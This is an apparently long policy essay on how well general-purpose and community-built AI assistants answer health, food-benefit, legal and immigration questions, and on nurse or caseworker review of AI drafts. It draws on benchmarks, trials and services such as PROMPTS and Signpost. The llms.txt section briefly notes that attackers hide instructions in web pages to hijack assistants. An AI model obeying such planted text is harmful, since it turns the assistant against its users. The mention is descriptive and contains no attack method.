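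ChatGPT Health has grown quickly. OpenAI announced it in January (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026), opened it to US adults on free and paid plans in July, and expanded it again in November (Ubergizmo, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms*, 2026). Users can connect medical records and Apple Health data so that ChatGPT can compare a new lab result with earlier ones. Companies are also competing for hospitals and clinics as customers. Anthropic has Claude for Healthcare, and in November OpenAI introduced agents that operate healthcare software (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). The same release included an upgraded clinical search and more than 20 plugins (Pennic, *HLTH26*, 2026).

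OpenAI's privacy protections are more detailed than most community groups could build, but they don't cover every conversation about health. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it uses connected records. OpenAI does not train its models on those records or on conversations that draw on them, and it deletes the synced data within 30 days of a user disconnecting the source. Health conversations that don't use connected records follow the user's ordinary training setting. A tenant who types in a diagnosis while asking about an eviction may not know what that setting is.

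Money also buys support for more languages, but narrow assistants can benefit from this too. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) compared medical models and found that most did badly on a Chinese-language test. Those built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better, which the paper attributes to Qwen's stronger multilingual foundations. This suggests that much of the ability comes from the base model. A tenants' group that rents a strong multilingual model gets the same ability, though it still has to check the answers in each language.

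For rules that change, the general-purpose assistants rely on web search and links to sources, so they can repeat errors like the old eviction deadline. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported in *SNAP Outreach for Veterans* that the federal government's own SNAP eligibility website had outdated information about whether veterans lose benefits after a set time if they don't meet work requirements.

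Referral is the least developed safeguard. Vals AI and the funder NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that 21 of them gave a national legal directory in at least 70% of their final responses. Vals AI's experts pointed out that a directory can leave users to work out which of the listed programmes serves their area. A tenant in Sacramento with two court days left needs the phone number of a programme that serves Sacramento and will answer the call.

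### Every subject at once

When a company releases a better model, answers about asthma, wages and evictions can all improve on the same day, without any work by community organizations. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, for example, Guarino asked successive models whether someone with $10,000 in savings could get SNAP. Older models answered that the person was probably not eligible. Models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, correctly replied that it depends on the state, and that 37 states and Washington, DC, have no limit on assets.

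The improvement is less even than supporters sometimes suggest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ranks first on PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), which tests how accurately models calculate a household's taxes and benefits, but it scored ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on Vals AI's SNAP test. Users also don't all get the improvement at the same time. When OpenAI launched its health features in July, it offered its strongest health model to paying users and a lighter one to everyone else.

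Still, the trend has persuaded some people who fund new projects. In June 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen, who runs the grant programme Emergent Ventures, wrote a short post on the blog Marginal Revolution titled *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. Cowen was not surprised by the result, and he wrote that it, along with the more general version of the point, is "one big reason" why Emergent Ventures rejects a fairly large number of proposals rather quickly. He doesn't explain his reasoning, but presumably he thinks a grant for a specialized tool would pay for something the next general model will do better for free.

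The published version of the study behind the post, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Both are commercial products built for clinicians, so a funder can learn little from the study about a tool that a community runs for its own members. The finding is also in dispute. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence, although OpenEvidence ran the data collection.

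### The bitter lesson

Cowen's view has a well-known precedent in AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of the field. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to them. Then progress levels off, and eventually a general method that uses far more computing power overtakes the program. The lesson is bitter because building in the researchers' expertise turns out to have been unnecessary.

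Chess is Sutton's first example. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode what people understand about the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of possible moves. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

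Chatbots fit this history quite well. People's Law School moved Beagle from Rasa to a general language model. Models with extra medical training also seem to follow the pattern. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that such training improved two small models by about 17% and 20% over their base models, but a small Qwen model with no medical training had the best average score in the comparison. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that general models consistently beat medical ones, and suggests this is probably because they are larger.

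Specialized training may still be worth adding to a general model. *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical training improved models on most of its tests, and predicts that the best general models would benefit too. The training would have to be repeated for each new generation of models, which a company might manage but a clinic probably could not.

Most community-built assistants don't specialize in that way, however. They give documents to an unmodified model. Whether Sutton's argument applies to them depends on what the model is missing. A chess program can learn by playing itself because the rules of chess are complete and known in advance. But if a county office has never published its own procedure for rescheduling a missed SNAP interview, no amount of computation will reveal it, because it can't be deduced from anything the model could have read.

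Vals AI's experts found that models consistently struggled with questions of this kind. In its original June analysis, Vals AI told developers that "the bottleneck is data, not model capability", and that general improvements to the models would not be enough. The second claim now looks overstated, because by October Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, had scored more than six points above the best model from the June study. Unpublished rules do limit what a general-purpose assistant can get right, but the models were apparently not yet near that limit.

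Other local facts are public but hard to find. In the legal test, models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% when they had to name a specific service. Legal aid offices generally publish their addresses and the counties they cover, so it looks like better searching could solve this problem. Sutton's argument is much stronger for these facts than for the county office's unwritten procedure.

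Sutton also wants "AI agents that can discover like we can", and such an agent could, in principle, phone the county office and ask. But Vals AI notes that callers to state benefits offices often wait more than an hour, and thousands of agents asking the same question would make the queue longer. It would take far less effort for one person to ask once and publish the answer. Somebody local would then have to keep that answer current, which is curation again, but this wouldn't require running a chatbot.

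### Supplying sources and tests

This suggests that community organizations could instead leave the assistant to the large companies and supply the reliable local sources and good test questions that those companies lack. Some of this takes no new technology. If Legal Services of Northern California deleted its packet with the old eviction deadline, that would remove one wrong source for every assistant that searches the web. In Marin County, Burns discovered that the county's security settings had been blocking many harmless bots, which kept public information from people who rely on chatbots.

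A newer method is llms.txt, a plain text file that a website's owner publishes for AI systems to read, proposed by the software developer Jeremy Howard. Websites already have a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages automated programs may visit. An llms.txt file describes what those pages are and how to use them. Howard mainly intends it to be used when someone asks a chatbot a question. If the developer has built the assistant to check for the file, the software fetches it along with the site's pages and adds its text to the prompt, so the model can take it into account when answering.

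The State of Maryland has such a file on its main website, with guidance last updated in December 2025. In it, the state tells AI systems that they:

- may summarize its pages for general information;
- should not infer whether someone is eligible for a benefit beyond what the pages state;
- should not paraphrase emergency alerts, and should send people to the state's official alert channels instead;
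- should not assume that a stored copy of a page is still current.

The file also contains a pattern for building links to the state's search engine, so an assistant without a reliable answer about cash assistance could give the user a link to search for it. Ray Bell, who directs Maryland's AI products, described the file to StateScoop as a "reading list of our most trusted content". That description is generous, because the file names broad topics such as benefits and services but doesn't point to the page with the current SNAP rules. A tenants' group could do better with a much shorter file that links to the one correct page on eviction deadlines and gives the group's phone number.

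Developers can ignore all of this. They decide whether their software looks for the file, how much weight the model gives it, and what happens when it conflicts with another page. They have good reason to be wary, since attackers hide instructions in web pages to hijack assistants. John Mueller of Google said in 2025 that "no AI system currently uses llms.txt". Bell reported significant requests for Maryland's file within days of its publication, but these show only that programs fetched the file, not that any answers changed.

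Maryland can use the text file to ask every AI company not to guess at eligibility. As Anthropic's customer, it can also specify an assistant that looks for programmes a family might qualify for, and it can presumably refuse to launch the assistant if it does this badly. Few tenants' groups will ever be that large a customer.

Tests may give outsiders more influence than files do, because a bad result is public and a competitor can advertise a better one. Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* says the company developed its SNAP test with two civic organizations, the Center for Civic Futures and Code for America. The test has 459 scenarios with about seven criteria each, and SNAP experts checked them. Legal aid experts helped write the 504 scenarios in the legal test, half of which Vals AI keeps private. Smaller groups can do this too. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*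 describes a modest set of benefits questions, with answers scored for accuracy, adherence to policy, completeness, safety and tone. If a tenants' group contributed the fifty questions it hears most often, and developers acted on the results, people who had never heard of the group would benefit.

However, the developers don't have to act. Vals AI recommends llms.txt files, but it doesn't think supplying general-purpose assistants with information is enough. It also advises states to steer residents away from general chatbots for now, and eventually to build narrow ones that draw on internal manuals and local procedures. Some of what a community organization knows, such as which clerk will accept a late form, could never go on a public page.

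### One company's defaults, and nobody's job to fix them

Tang's complaint that a small group of companies sets the terms for everyone applies fully to general-purpose assistants. If OpenAI's model tends to recommend settling with a landlord, millions of tenants get the same advice. Supporters reply that a general-purpose assistant is better at accommodating disagreement, because each user can tell it what they want. A tenant who would rather negotiate than fight can ask about that, whatever most of the local tenants' group prefers. This is an advantage for people who are in the minority in their own community.

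A general-purpose assistant works only for people who know what to ask for. Lind gives the example of someone considering applying for asylum who doesn't know that the government generally denies applications from people who have been in the country for more than a year. If they never mention their arrival date, the chatbot may never raise the problem. Assistants can ask follow-up questions, and in Vals AI's SNAP test this ability raised scores more than web search did. A community organization can go further and have its assistant always ask for the arrival date first, because the organization has seen people miss the deadline.

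The other objection is that no one at a large company has promised to keep one county's rules correct, whatever legal duty the company may have to people it misleads. Suppose an assistant gives forty people a month the wrong address for a courthouse in Fresno. A company with hundreds of millions of users would probably not notice the error, though it may be the most important thing for a Fresno tenants' group to fix that week. Supporters fairly answer that the company can correct a fault for everybody at once when it finds one, and that a volunteer group's promise is worth little if the volunteer has left. But a local organization that finds the mistake can correct only its own page, then wait to see whether the assistant's answer changes.

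## The case for keeping trained staff between the AI and the public

Most assistants, narrow or general-purpose, send their answers straight to the person who asked. In a third arrangement, human review, the AI sorts incoming questions and drafts replies. Trained staff, such as nurses, caseworkers or legal advocates, check the drafts or take over questions that are urgent or uncertain.

Aid organizations seem to favor keeping trained staff between the AI and the public. *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (Mandefro, 2026) compared 11 humanitarian AI projects, all of which had people check the AI's output. The organizations mostly reported on themselves, and the projects range from flood forecasts to chatbots, so this is better evidence of what aid workers want than of what works. In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (2026), Jeannie Annan, the IRC's chief research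 and innovation officer, similarly argues that aid groups should use AI, but only with evidence, oversight and strict safeguards.

### What people do with a good answer

An accurate model can still leave its users badly informed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. They asked which conditions could explain the symptoms and which service the patient needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the latter group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the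 National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the full cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right service 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right service less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right service about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

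Some of the loss occurred during the conversation, where the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out necessary information. More was lost afterwards, because users often didn't act on correct suggestions. The models offered about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and users struggled to tell which. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly sent to emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

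The study supports human review, up to a point. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and a nurse can do the same by phone. But no group in the study talked to a nurse, so it didn't measure how much a nurse would help. It also gives little support to a weaker form of review, in which staff only compare the draft with the user's message, because they have the same incomplete message the model had. If a pregnant woman asks about a headache and doesn't mention her blurred vision, a reviewer who doesn't ask her about other symptoms will approve a sensible draft about rest and water.

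Bean and colleagues collected the data for their Oxford-led study between August and October 2024, so all three models they tested are now very old, and their participants were only imagining that they were ill. Newer models may well get more of the relevant details from users. Follow-up questions helped models a good deal in Vals AI's SNAP test, for example. But higher exam scores wouldn't show that newer models help people more, because scores on medical exam questions in the Oxford-led study were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. Simulated patients, played by a model, didn't predict the participants' results either, since they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Finding out whether people do better with current models would require repeating the experiment with real people.

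*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) is a more recent test, but it isn't a replication because it didn't involve human users. It covers 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), it also advised immediate care for 64.8% of the people who were safe. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls this the first independent safety evaluation since the product's January launch. OpenAI has expanded the product twice since then, so the rates may be out of date.

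Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses Bean's study and related work in UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now, and thinks clinicians still have an advantage over them in real situations.

These results are also a problem for human review, because software often decides which users reach a person, and a nurse never sees an emergency that the software fails to refer.

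### How a question reaches a person

Imagine a clinic that runs a text line for pregnant women and uses AI to help its nurses:

1. Software reads each message and scores how urgent it looks. The word "bleeding" raises the score, and "avocado" doesn't.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the message goes straight to a nurse, who can read the woman's earlier questions and call her.
3. For the remaining messages, the AI drafts a reply from the clinic's documents.
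4. If the documents don't answer the question, the software marks it as uncertain and passes it to a nurse too.
5. A staff member approves, edits or discards each draft. In a looser version, the software sends routine replies by itself and staff check a sample afterwards.
6. When staff find a wrong answer, they correct the document behind it.

The clinic has to choose the threshold in step 2. Say the line gets 1,000 messages a day, 20 of them describe an emergency, and a nurse needs six minutes for each message. These invented figures show how the choice might look:

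| Nurses take messages scoring above | Messages for nurses | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | Nurse hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 out of 100 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 out of 100 | 150 | 18 | 2 | 15 |
| 20 out of 100 | 400 | 19 | 1 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 takes ten more hours and catches three more emergencies. Lowering it again to 20 takes another 25 hours and catches one more. If $p$ is the chance that a message is an emergency, $c$ is the cost of a nurse reading it and $L$ is the harm done by missing an emergency, the clinic should pass the message on when

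$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

A clinic that would spend up to 50 nurse hours to catch one more emergency is treating $L$ as 500 times $c$. It should choose the lowest threshold in the table but go no lower, because finding the last emergency would require a nurse to read 600 more messages, which would take 60 hours. Any clinic that doesn't have a nurse read every message is making some version of this calculation, though people may reasonably find it unpleasant.

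The calculation assumes that the clinic has enough nurses. Three nurses on eight-hour shifts can handle 240 messages a day. At the lowest threshold, 160 flagged messages would be left at the end of the day, and an emergency might be among them. A low threshold can therefore cause the delays it was meant to prevent. A better sorting model would help more than a different threshold because it could catch more emergencies without flagging more messages.

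The clinic also won't know what it misses unless nurses read some of the messages the software did not flag. At the middle threshold, 850 messages a day go unflagged and two of them are emergencies. Nurses who read a random tenth of those would find a missed emergency about once every five days. That's too slow to protect the woman who sent it, but the clinic would learn whether the threshold is in the right place.

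### PROMPTS

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit that works to improve maternity care in public facilities, came to this arrangement more or less by accident. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), an automated service texted pregnant women appointment reminders, and the women started writing back. Some asked whether avocados were safe to eat, others whether swelling or headaches were normal. Jacaranda hired nurses to answer the questions one by one. Jay Patel, its director of technology, remembers fewer than 100 questions a day when Patel joined, compared with about 15,000 now.

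The service, called PROMPTS, is free and works by text message on any basic phone. Since 2020, developers have built software that interprets messages in English, Swahili and Sheng (a Nairobi mix of the two) and sorts them by urgency. It flags about 7% as potentially urgent. Those messages bypass the AI and go into a special queue, where a nurse can look at the woman's question history and call her. A team of 18 nurses monitors the service around the clock, responds to questions and audits the quality of the answers.

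Javaid Iqbal Sofi, who researches AI policy at Virginia Tech, asks what happens if a woman describes something urgent and the system treats it as routine. Auditing can reveal a pattern of missed emergencies, but an auditor who reads the message the next day may be too late to help her. Smisha Agarwal, who directs global digital health at Johns Hopkins University, says such services work best where the health system already functions. A nurse can tell a woman to go to hospital at 2 a.m., but that helps only if she can get there and the hospital can treat her.

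Mothers influence PROMPTS through the questions they send and an anonymous channel for reporting on their care. But Jacaranda runs PROMPTS, so it is community-built only in a weak sense.

### What the trials measured

Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* describes a cluster-randomized trial of PROMPTS with 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in eight Kenyan counties. Researchers randomly assigned whole facilities, not individual women, to one of two groups. At facilities in the first group, women who came for antenatal care were invited to join PROMPTS. Those who joined received 10 to 40 messages a month while pregnant and 10 a month in the year after the birth. Women at the other facilities received the usual care but could still sign up on their own. About 85% of the invited women enrolled, compared with under 10%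 at the comparison facilities.

| Area | Result at the facilities that offered PROMPTS |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Better for danger signs in pregnancy and signs of labor; no effect for danger signs in mothers or babies after the birth |
| Preparation for the birth | Up by nearly 10% |
| Routine visits | More women had the recommended number before and after the birth, with a 17% increase after it |
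| Content of postnatal visits | Discussions of the mother's own health up by 8%, examinations up by 13% |
| Newborn care | Better breastfeeding practices, more babies sleeping on their backs, more singing and talking to them |

The increases after the birth are relative, so if 30 in every 100 women would otherwise have had the recommended postnatal visits, a 17% increase brings that to about 35. That is still a good result for a service that cost 74 cents per woman enrolled. Using PROMPTS probably had a somewhat larger effect than these averages, since some invited women never joined and some women in the comparison group did.

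The trial relied on phone surveys, so the results depend on what women remembered and were willing to report. Women who had received texts about how babies should sleep knew which answer the interviewer hoped to hear. The researchers compared the whole service with no service, so reminders alone might explain the extra visits, with no contribution from the helpdesk or the AI. The trial also predates the present system, so it can't show whether AI sorting is as safe as having nurses read every message.

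The lack of effect on knowledge of danger signs after birth matters especially for human review, because a nurse can only respond to symptoms the mother thinks are worth mentioning.

The trial measured knowledge and behavior, not deaths or complications. A later Kenyan trial measured health outcomes, but it tested AI that advises clinicians. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized clinical officers at 16 primary care facilities to work with or without a language model between April and July 2025. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the model read the clinicians' notes as they typed and warned them about possible problems with a diagnosis or treatment. Patients never saw the model, and clinicians chose which advice to follow.

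The clinicians who had the model wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatments. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, which is not a significant difference. Only about 200 of the 9,691 patients had a treatment failure, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result is still a reason not to assume that the changes women reported in the PROMPTS trial led to fewer complications.

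### Signpost AI

The IRC was more cautious with Signpost, an information service for displaced people that it runs with other organizations. Signpost began in 2015, when refugees were crossing the Mediterranean toward Greece and Italy, and its staff have since held about 500,000 one-to-one consultations online. After hearing a radio story about ChatGPT in December 2022, Andre Heller, Signpost's program director, was certain that a language model would eventually do everything Signpost did, faster and more cheaply, though probably much less well. The team decided to learn to use such models responsibly before others used them badly.

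Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* describes an early version of its chatbot, using the example of a man in Baghdad who asks how to get a passport. The chatbot uses RAG to draw on almost 30,000 articles that Signpost has written and on its lists of local services. Its prompt contains 166 rules, including one to answer only from the knowledge base. A second, smaller model checks the draft against 58 further rules and rewrites or removes whatever breaks them. Signpost was still building the option to ask for a human when it wrote the explainer.

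Long lists of rules need checking too. One of the 58 rules requires the AI to list its sources and "never fabricate fake sources unless specifically instructed to", an exception that a humanitarian organization is unlikely to want. The automated checks may also be stricter in one language than another. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* compared how such tools scored English and Farsi answers in a humanitarian setting under identical policies, and found gaps and inconsistencies.

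Beaty (2024) reports in *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* that local organizations vet the information so that it is up to date and sensitive to people's circumstances. They control the sources, but not the software or the choice of models.

Signpost's protection officers, who look after clients' safety, also noticed a fault that the rules had missed. The chatbot used "directive language", ordering people in an authoritative tone to take action. In response, Signpost added a fourth standard, on managing expectations, to its quality framework. The other three say that a reply should take account of trauma, focus on the client's own concern and do no harm. Signpost also considered other standards, including one for accuracy, but decided that the four already covered some of them.

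That choice affects how to read the results of the pilots. According to the International Rescue Committee, the early systems met its quality standards about 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, but people had to review the answers before sharing them. If the pilots used the four standards, the 75% is not an accuracy rate, because a reply could fail for being too bossy. Either way, roughly one draft in four wasn't good enough to send. The productivity figure is still encouraging, since a moderator who used to handle ten questions could handle nearly 17 in the same time, even with drafts that often needed work.

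Signpost then considered letting the AI answer clients directly. In its roadmap for 2025, it planned to study which kinds of answers had failed in the pilots, set standards for when the AI should defer to a moderator, and finish a "go/no-go" framework by March, with a final report on deployment in April. The IRC's later account indicates that it did allow some direct answers. It describes AI agents piloted in eight countries that supported staff and, "in some contexts", engaged with users directly. The account doesn't name those contexts or the standard the agents had to meet, so it isn't evidence that direct answers were generally approved. *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (November 2026), from Cisco, a longtime funder of the service, still described the newest version, SignpostChat, as a way for caseworkers to keep pace with more inquiries.

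### Cost, delay and reviewers who stop reading

Trained staff are expensive, and a service that depends on them is vulnerable when funding falls. Signpost grew from three employees to more than 300, but after the 2025 aid cuts it gave up its independence and merged its technology team with another at the IRC.

Supporters reply that sorting the messages makes the staff affordable. If Jacaranda's 18 nurses each worked eight hours every day and answered all 15,000 daily messages, they would have about 35 seconds per message. If they answer only the flagged 7%, they have about eight minutes per message, although auditing and days off reduce that. For many organizations, the fair comparison is therefore between this arrangement and a helpline that could answer only a small fraction of the questions.

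Review also takes time. According to Signpost's roadmap, moderators could not always answer emergency queries immediately, since messages came in waves and often outside business hours. When the articles didn't cover a question, the moderator waited for an editor to write a new one. AI drafts should shorten most of these waits, but someone still has to be on duty to approve them. Some questions can wait until morning, such as one from a tenant with eight court days left, but a woman who is bleeding needs an answer immediately. A small tenants' group could let its assistant answer routine questions at night, alert an advocate when a deadline is close, and give everyone else the number of a legal aid line.

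The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers may approve drafts without properly reading them. Mandefro treats human oversight as a protection against uncritical acceptance, but reviewers can be uncritical too. The problem may get worse as the AI improves. A moderator who finds a problem in one draft out of four has a reason to keep reading, but if the error rate falls to one in 200, the moderator may approve the bad draft without noticing the problem.

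Trained people don't always add much, even when they pay attention. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than they did without it, and worse than the AI did alone. In another, doctors using language models were only slightly better at diagnosis than unassisted doctors, and again worse than the models alone. Reviewers can introduce errors as well as fix them. But these experiments tested people on cases where all the information was already in front of them. A nurse who calls a patient can learn something the model was never told, so staff time is probably better spent on calls than on approving drafts.

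Organizations can also have staff form their own view before they see the AI's. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a care plan before they saw the model's comments. They still changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients after reading the comments, so the AI's influence on trained staff can be large, for better or worse. When the AI writes the first draft, a supervisor can test reviewers by adding a few drafts with known mistakes, such as the old five-day eviction deadline, and making sure those drafts never reach real users. If reviewers approve half of the planted mistakes, they are probably missing many real ones too, and each reviewer may need fewer drafts to check.

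## Which kind of assistant gives more accurate answers

How many drafts staff need to check depends on how often the assistant is right. To compare the two kinds of assistant fairly, researchers would put real users' questions to a general-purpose assistant with web search and to a narrow assistant that runs on a similar base model but answers only from a curated corpus.

Each condition removes something that could make the comparison misleading. People use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with web search, so a test without search doesn't measure the answers they would get. If the two assistants run on different base models, the better answers may come from the better model rather than from the documents. Experts who write test questions tend to include the facts that matter, but a real tenant might ask how long they have to answer an "eviction notice" without saying which legal paper they received.

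The closest studies each fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Researchers have tested general-purpose models on food benefits and immigration without comparing them to a narrow assistant. The studies that compared the two kinds mostly used tools for doctors and lawyers.

### Food benefits

Vals AI ran its June 2026 SNAP test in four conditions. The model either had to answer the client's question at once or could hold a conversation first, and Vals AI tested each format with and without web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played the client, and Claude Opus 4.7 marked the answers against the experts' criteria, about seven for each of 230 questions.

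The table gives the average scores and those from a revised version that Vals AI updated in October. The October averages leave out Claude Fable 5, so the middle column shows the June averages recalculated without it.

| What the model could do | June, 13 models | June, without Fable 5 | October, same 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer once, no search | 42.9% | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Answer once, with search | 49.5% | 48.0% | 32.7% |
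| Hold a conversation, no search | 50.0% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Hold a conversation, with search | 56.3% | 55.0% | 58.4% |

Fable 5 had the best score in June, when its answers met 71.7% of the criteria with both aids. Vals AI described this as giving correct answers 71.7% of the time and concluded that no general-purpose model was good enough to trust with SNAP guidance. However, the score doesn't measure the share of questions the model got right, because an answer that omits the deadline can still meet six of seven criteria.

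An answer can also lose marks without putting anyone at risk. In one published conversation, the client asks how long leftover benefits stay on their card after they stop qualifying in Missouri. Federal rules let each state remove the money 274 days after either each deposit or the client's last use of the card. According to Vals AI's notes, Missouri counts from the deposit. The model couldn't confirm this because Missouri keeps its policy memos behind a password. Its answer included that caveat, advice to plan for the stricter rule, and the state's phone number. The answer met three of the five criteria, although a client who followed it would not have lost any benefits.

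A Missouri food bank could fill that gap with one sentence in its corpus, provided someone there knew the rule.

The conversation also shows a problem with the test. Vals AI gave its notes, including the Missouri rule, to the model playing the client. The model then generated a question about which of the two options Missouri used, but a real client would be unlikely to know there were two options. If the other conversations worked the same way, the scores with follow-up questions may be too high.

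The grading, however, probably lowers scores slightly. Opus 4.7's grades matched the experts' on 80.6% of a sample of 124 criteria. It failed 15 criteria that the experts passed, and passed 7 that they failed.

The models also had trouble with recent law, as well as with unpublished procedures and questions that combine several rules. They did poorly on Congress's 2025 changes to immigrants' eligibility, but fairly well on exceptions to the work requirements, which Congress changed at the same time. Vals AI suspects this is because people had written much more online about the work rules. If so, general-purpose models will tend to be weakest on new rules that affect people who are rarely written about.

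The models scored about as well in the ten states where counties, districts or regions administer SNAP as they did in the other states.

Some figures on the June page conflict. Vals AI gives both 45.2% and 43.8% for questions about overpayments and fraud, and both 12 and 13 as the number of models. A chart shows the models doing slightly better in states that run SNAP themselves, but Vals AI writes that they did slightly better in the other states. It also writes that follow-up questions added 7.6 points, which matches the average for 12 models but not for 13. Vals AI probably added Fable 5 after writing most of the analysis. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main result. More strangely, Vals AI retired this version as "saturated", meaning it had become too easy to separate the best models, when the top score was 71.7%.

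### What changed by October

The October revision matters more, because the same 12 models scored 13 to 15 points lower than in June when they had to answer immediately, but 3 or 4 points higher when they could hold a conversation. Since the models were the same, Vals AI must have changed the test or the grading, but it doesn't explain how. Follow-up questions seemed slightly more useful than web search in June, but in October they added about 24.5 points, compared with 4.5 for search. Conversation ranked first in both versions, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

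Comparisons within the October version are safer. Claude Opus 5 scores highest there at 76.9%, compared with 74.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 70.4% for Claude Fable 5. Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, scores 70.6%, lower than Opus 5.

Web search made some models worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 47.4% to 41.8% in June when it could search before answering, and it also lost points in October, with and without a conversation. Perhaps it found pages that were out of date or about another state. The test can't confirm this, but if true, it would be a reason to expect more accurate answers from a small set of checked documents than from the whole web.

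Vals AI recommends narrow chatbots to states but did not test any. It leaves the performance of models that work from trusted official documents to future research. Its recommendation is therefore based on an explanation of why general-purpose models fail, which seems plausible, rather than on evidence that narrow chatbots succeed.

A test in which local procedure matters much less gives the diagnosis some support. GPT-6 Sol got 95.0% of the tax and benefit amounts exactly right on PolicyEngine's PolicyBench, but met only 56.6% of the criteria on Vals AI's SNAP test. Doing the arithmetic correctly is evidently not enough to guide someone through the programme, which may require asking about their circumstances and knowing what the local office does.

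### Immigration

Immigration law has changed quickly since 2025, and outdated answers can do serious harm. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) has 262 questions that experts wrote from the viewpoints of seven kinds of people, such as international students, employers, and people with DACA, a programme that protects some immigrants who arrived as children. As in the SNAP test, each model talks to a simulated person, and an AI then grades the model against a rubric.

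Claude Fable 5.1 came first in October 2026 with 75.4%, but Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* adds that it gave a completely correct answer to only 26.3% of the questions. The two figures are compatible. If an answer has to meet $k$ criteria, and the model meets each one with probability $p$ independently of the others, the chance of meeting them all is

$$p^k$$

With $p = 0.754$ and $k = 5$, the chance that an answer meets all five criteria is about 24% if errors are independent. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5 on the SNAP test, with seven criteria and a score of 76.9%, gives about 16%. Errors tend to cluster on hard questions, so the true share of complete SNAP answers is probably higher than 16%, but likely far below 77%.

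The models' weakness on new law was much clearer here than in the SNAP test. They met 64.0% of the criteria on established law and 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. Web search helped, but the best model with search still met only 43.1% of the criteria on recent rules. Lind (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Ready to Tackle Immigration Law* that models with search supplied less than a third of the recent information experts wanted, which is presumably an average. Every model did worst on questions from university advisers and from people with fragile or temporary status.

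A good legal aid office could help most by keeping the corpus current. If a lawyer adds a new rule the week it takes effect, the model no longer has to find it among thousands of older pages. A neglected corpus would make answers less accurate, because an assistant that isn't allowed to search the web can't check whether its documents are out of date.

A comparison of legal research tools shows that this risk is real. In October 2025, Vals AI tested specialist products for lawyers against ChatGPT with web search. Both kinds could produce highly accurate answers, and their accuracy differed little. The specialist products scored 6 points higher on average for finding and citing valid sources. ChatGPT did better on sources only for questions that needed the most recent information. The comparison was head-to-head and included web search, a combination that the SNAP and immigration tests lacked.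 But the specialist products were commercial, and legal research questions are very different from those a tenant might send by text message.

### What better documents can fix

*LiveMedBench* helps distinguish missing knowledge from failure to use it. Researchers collected 2,756 medical cases from online communities where verified doctors reply to questions, and turned the doctors' advice into 16,702 grading criteria. They kept adding cases so they could test models on ones posted after the models' training ended.

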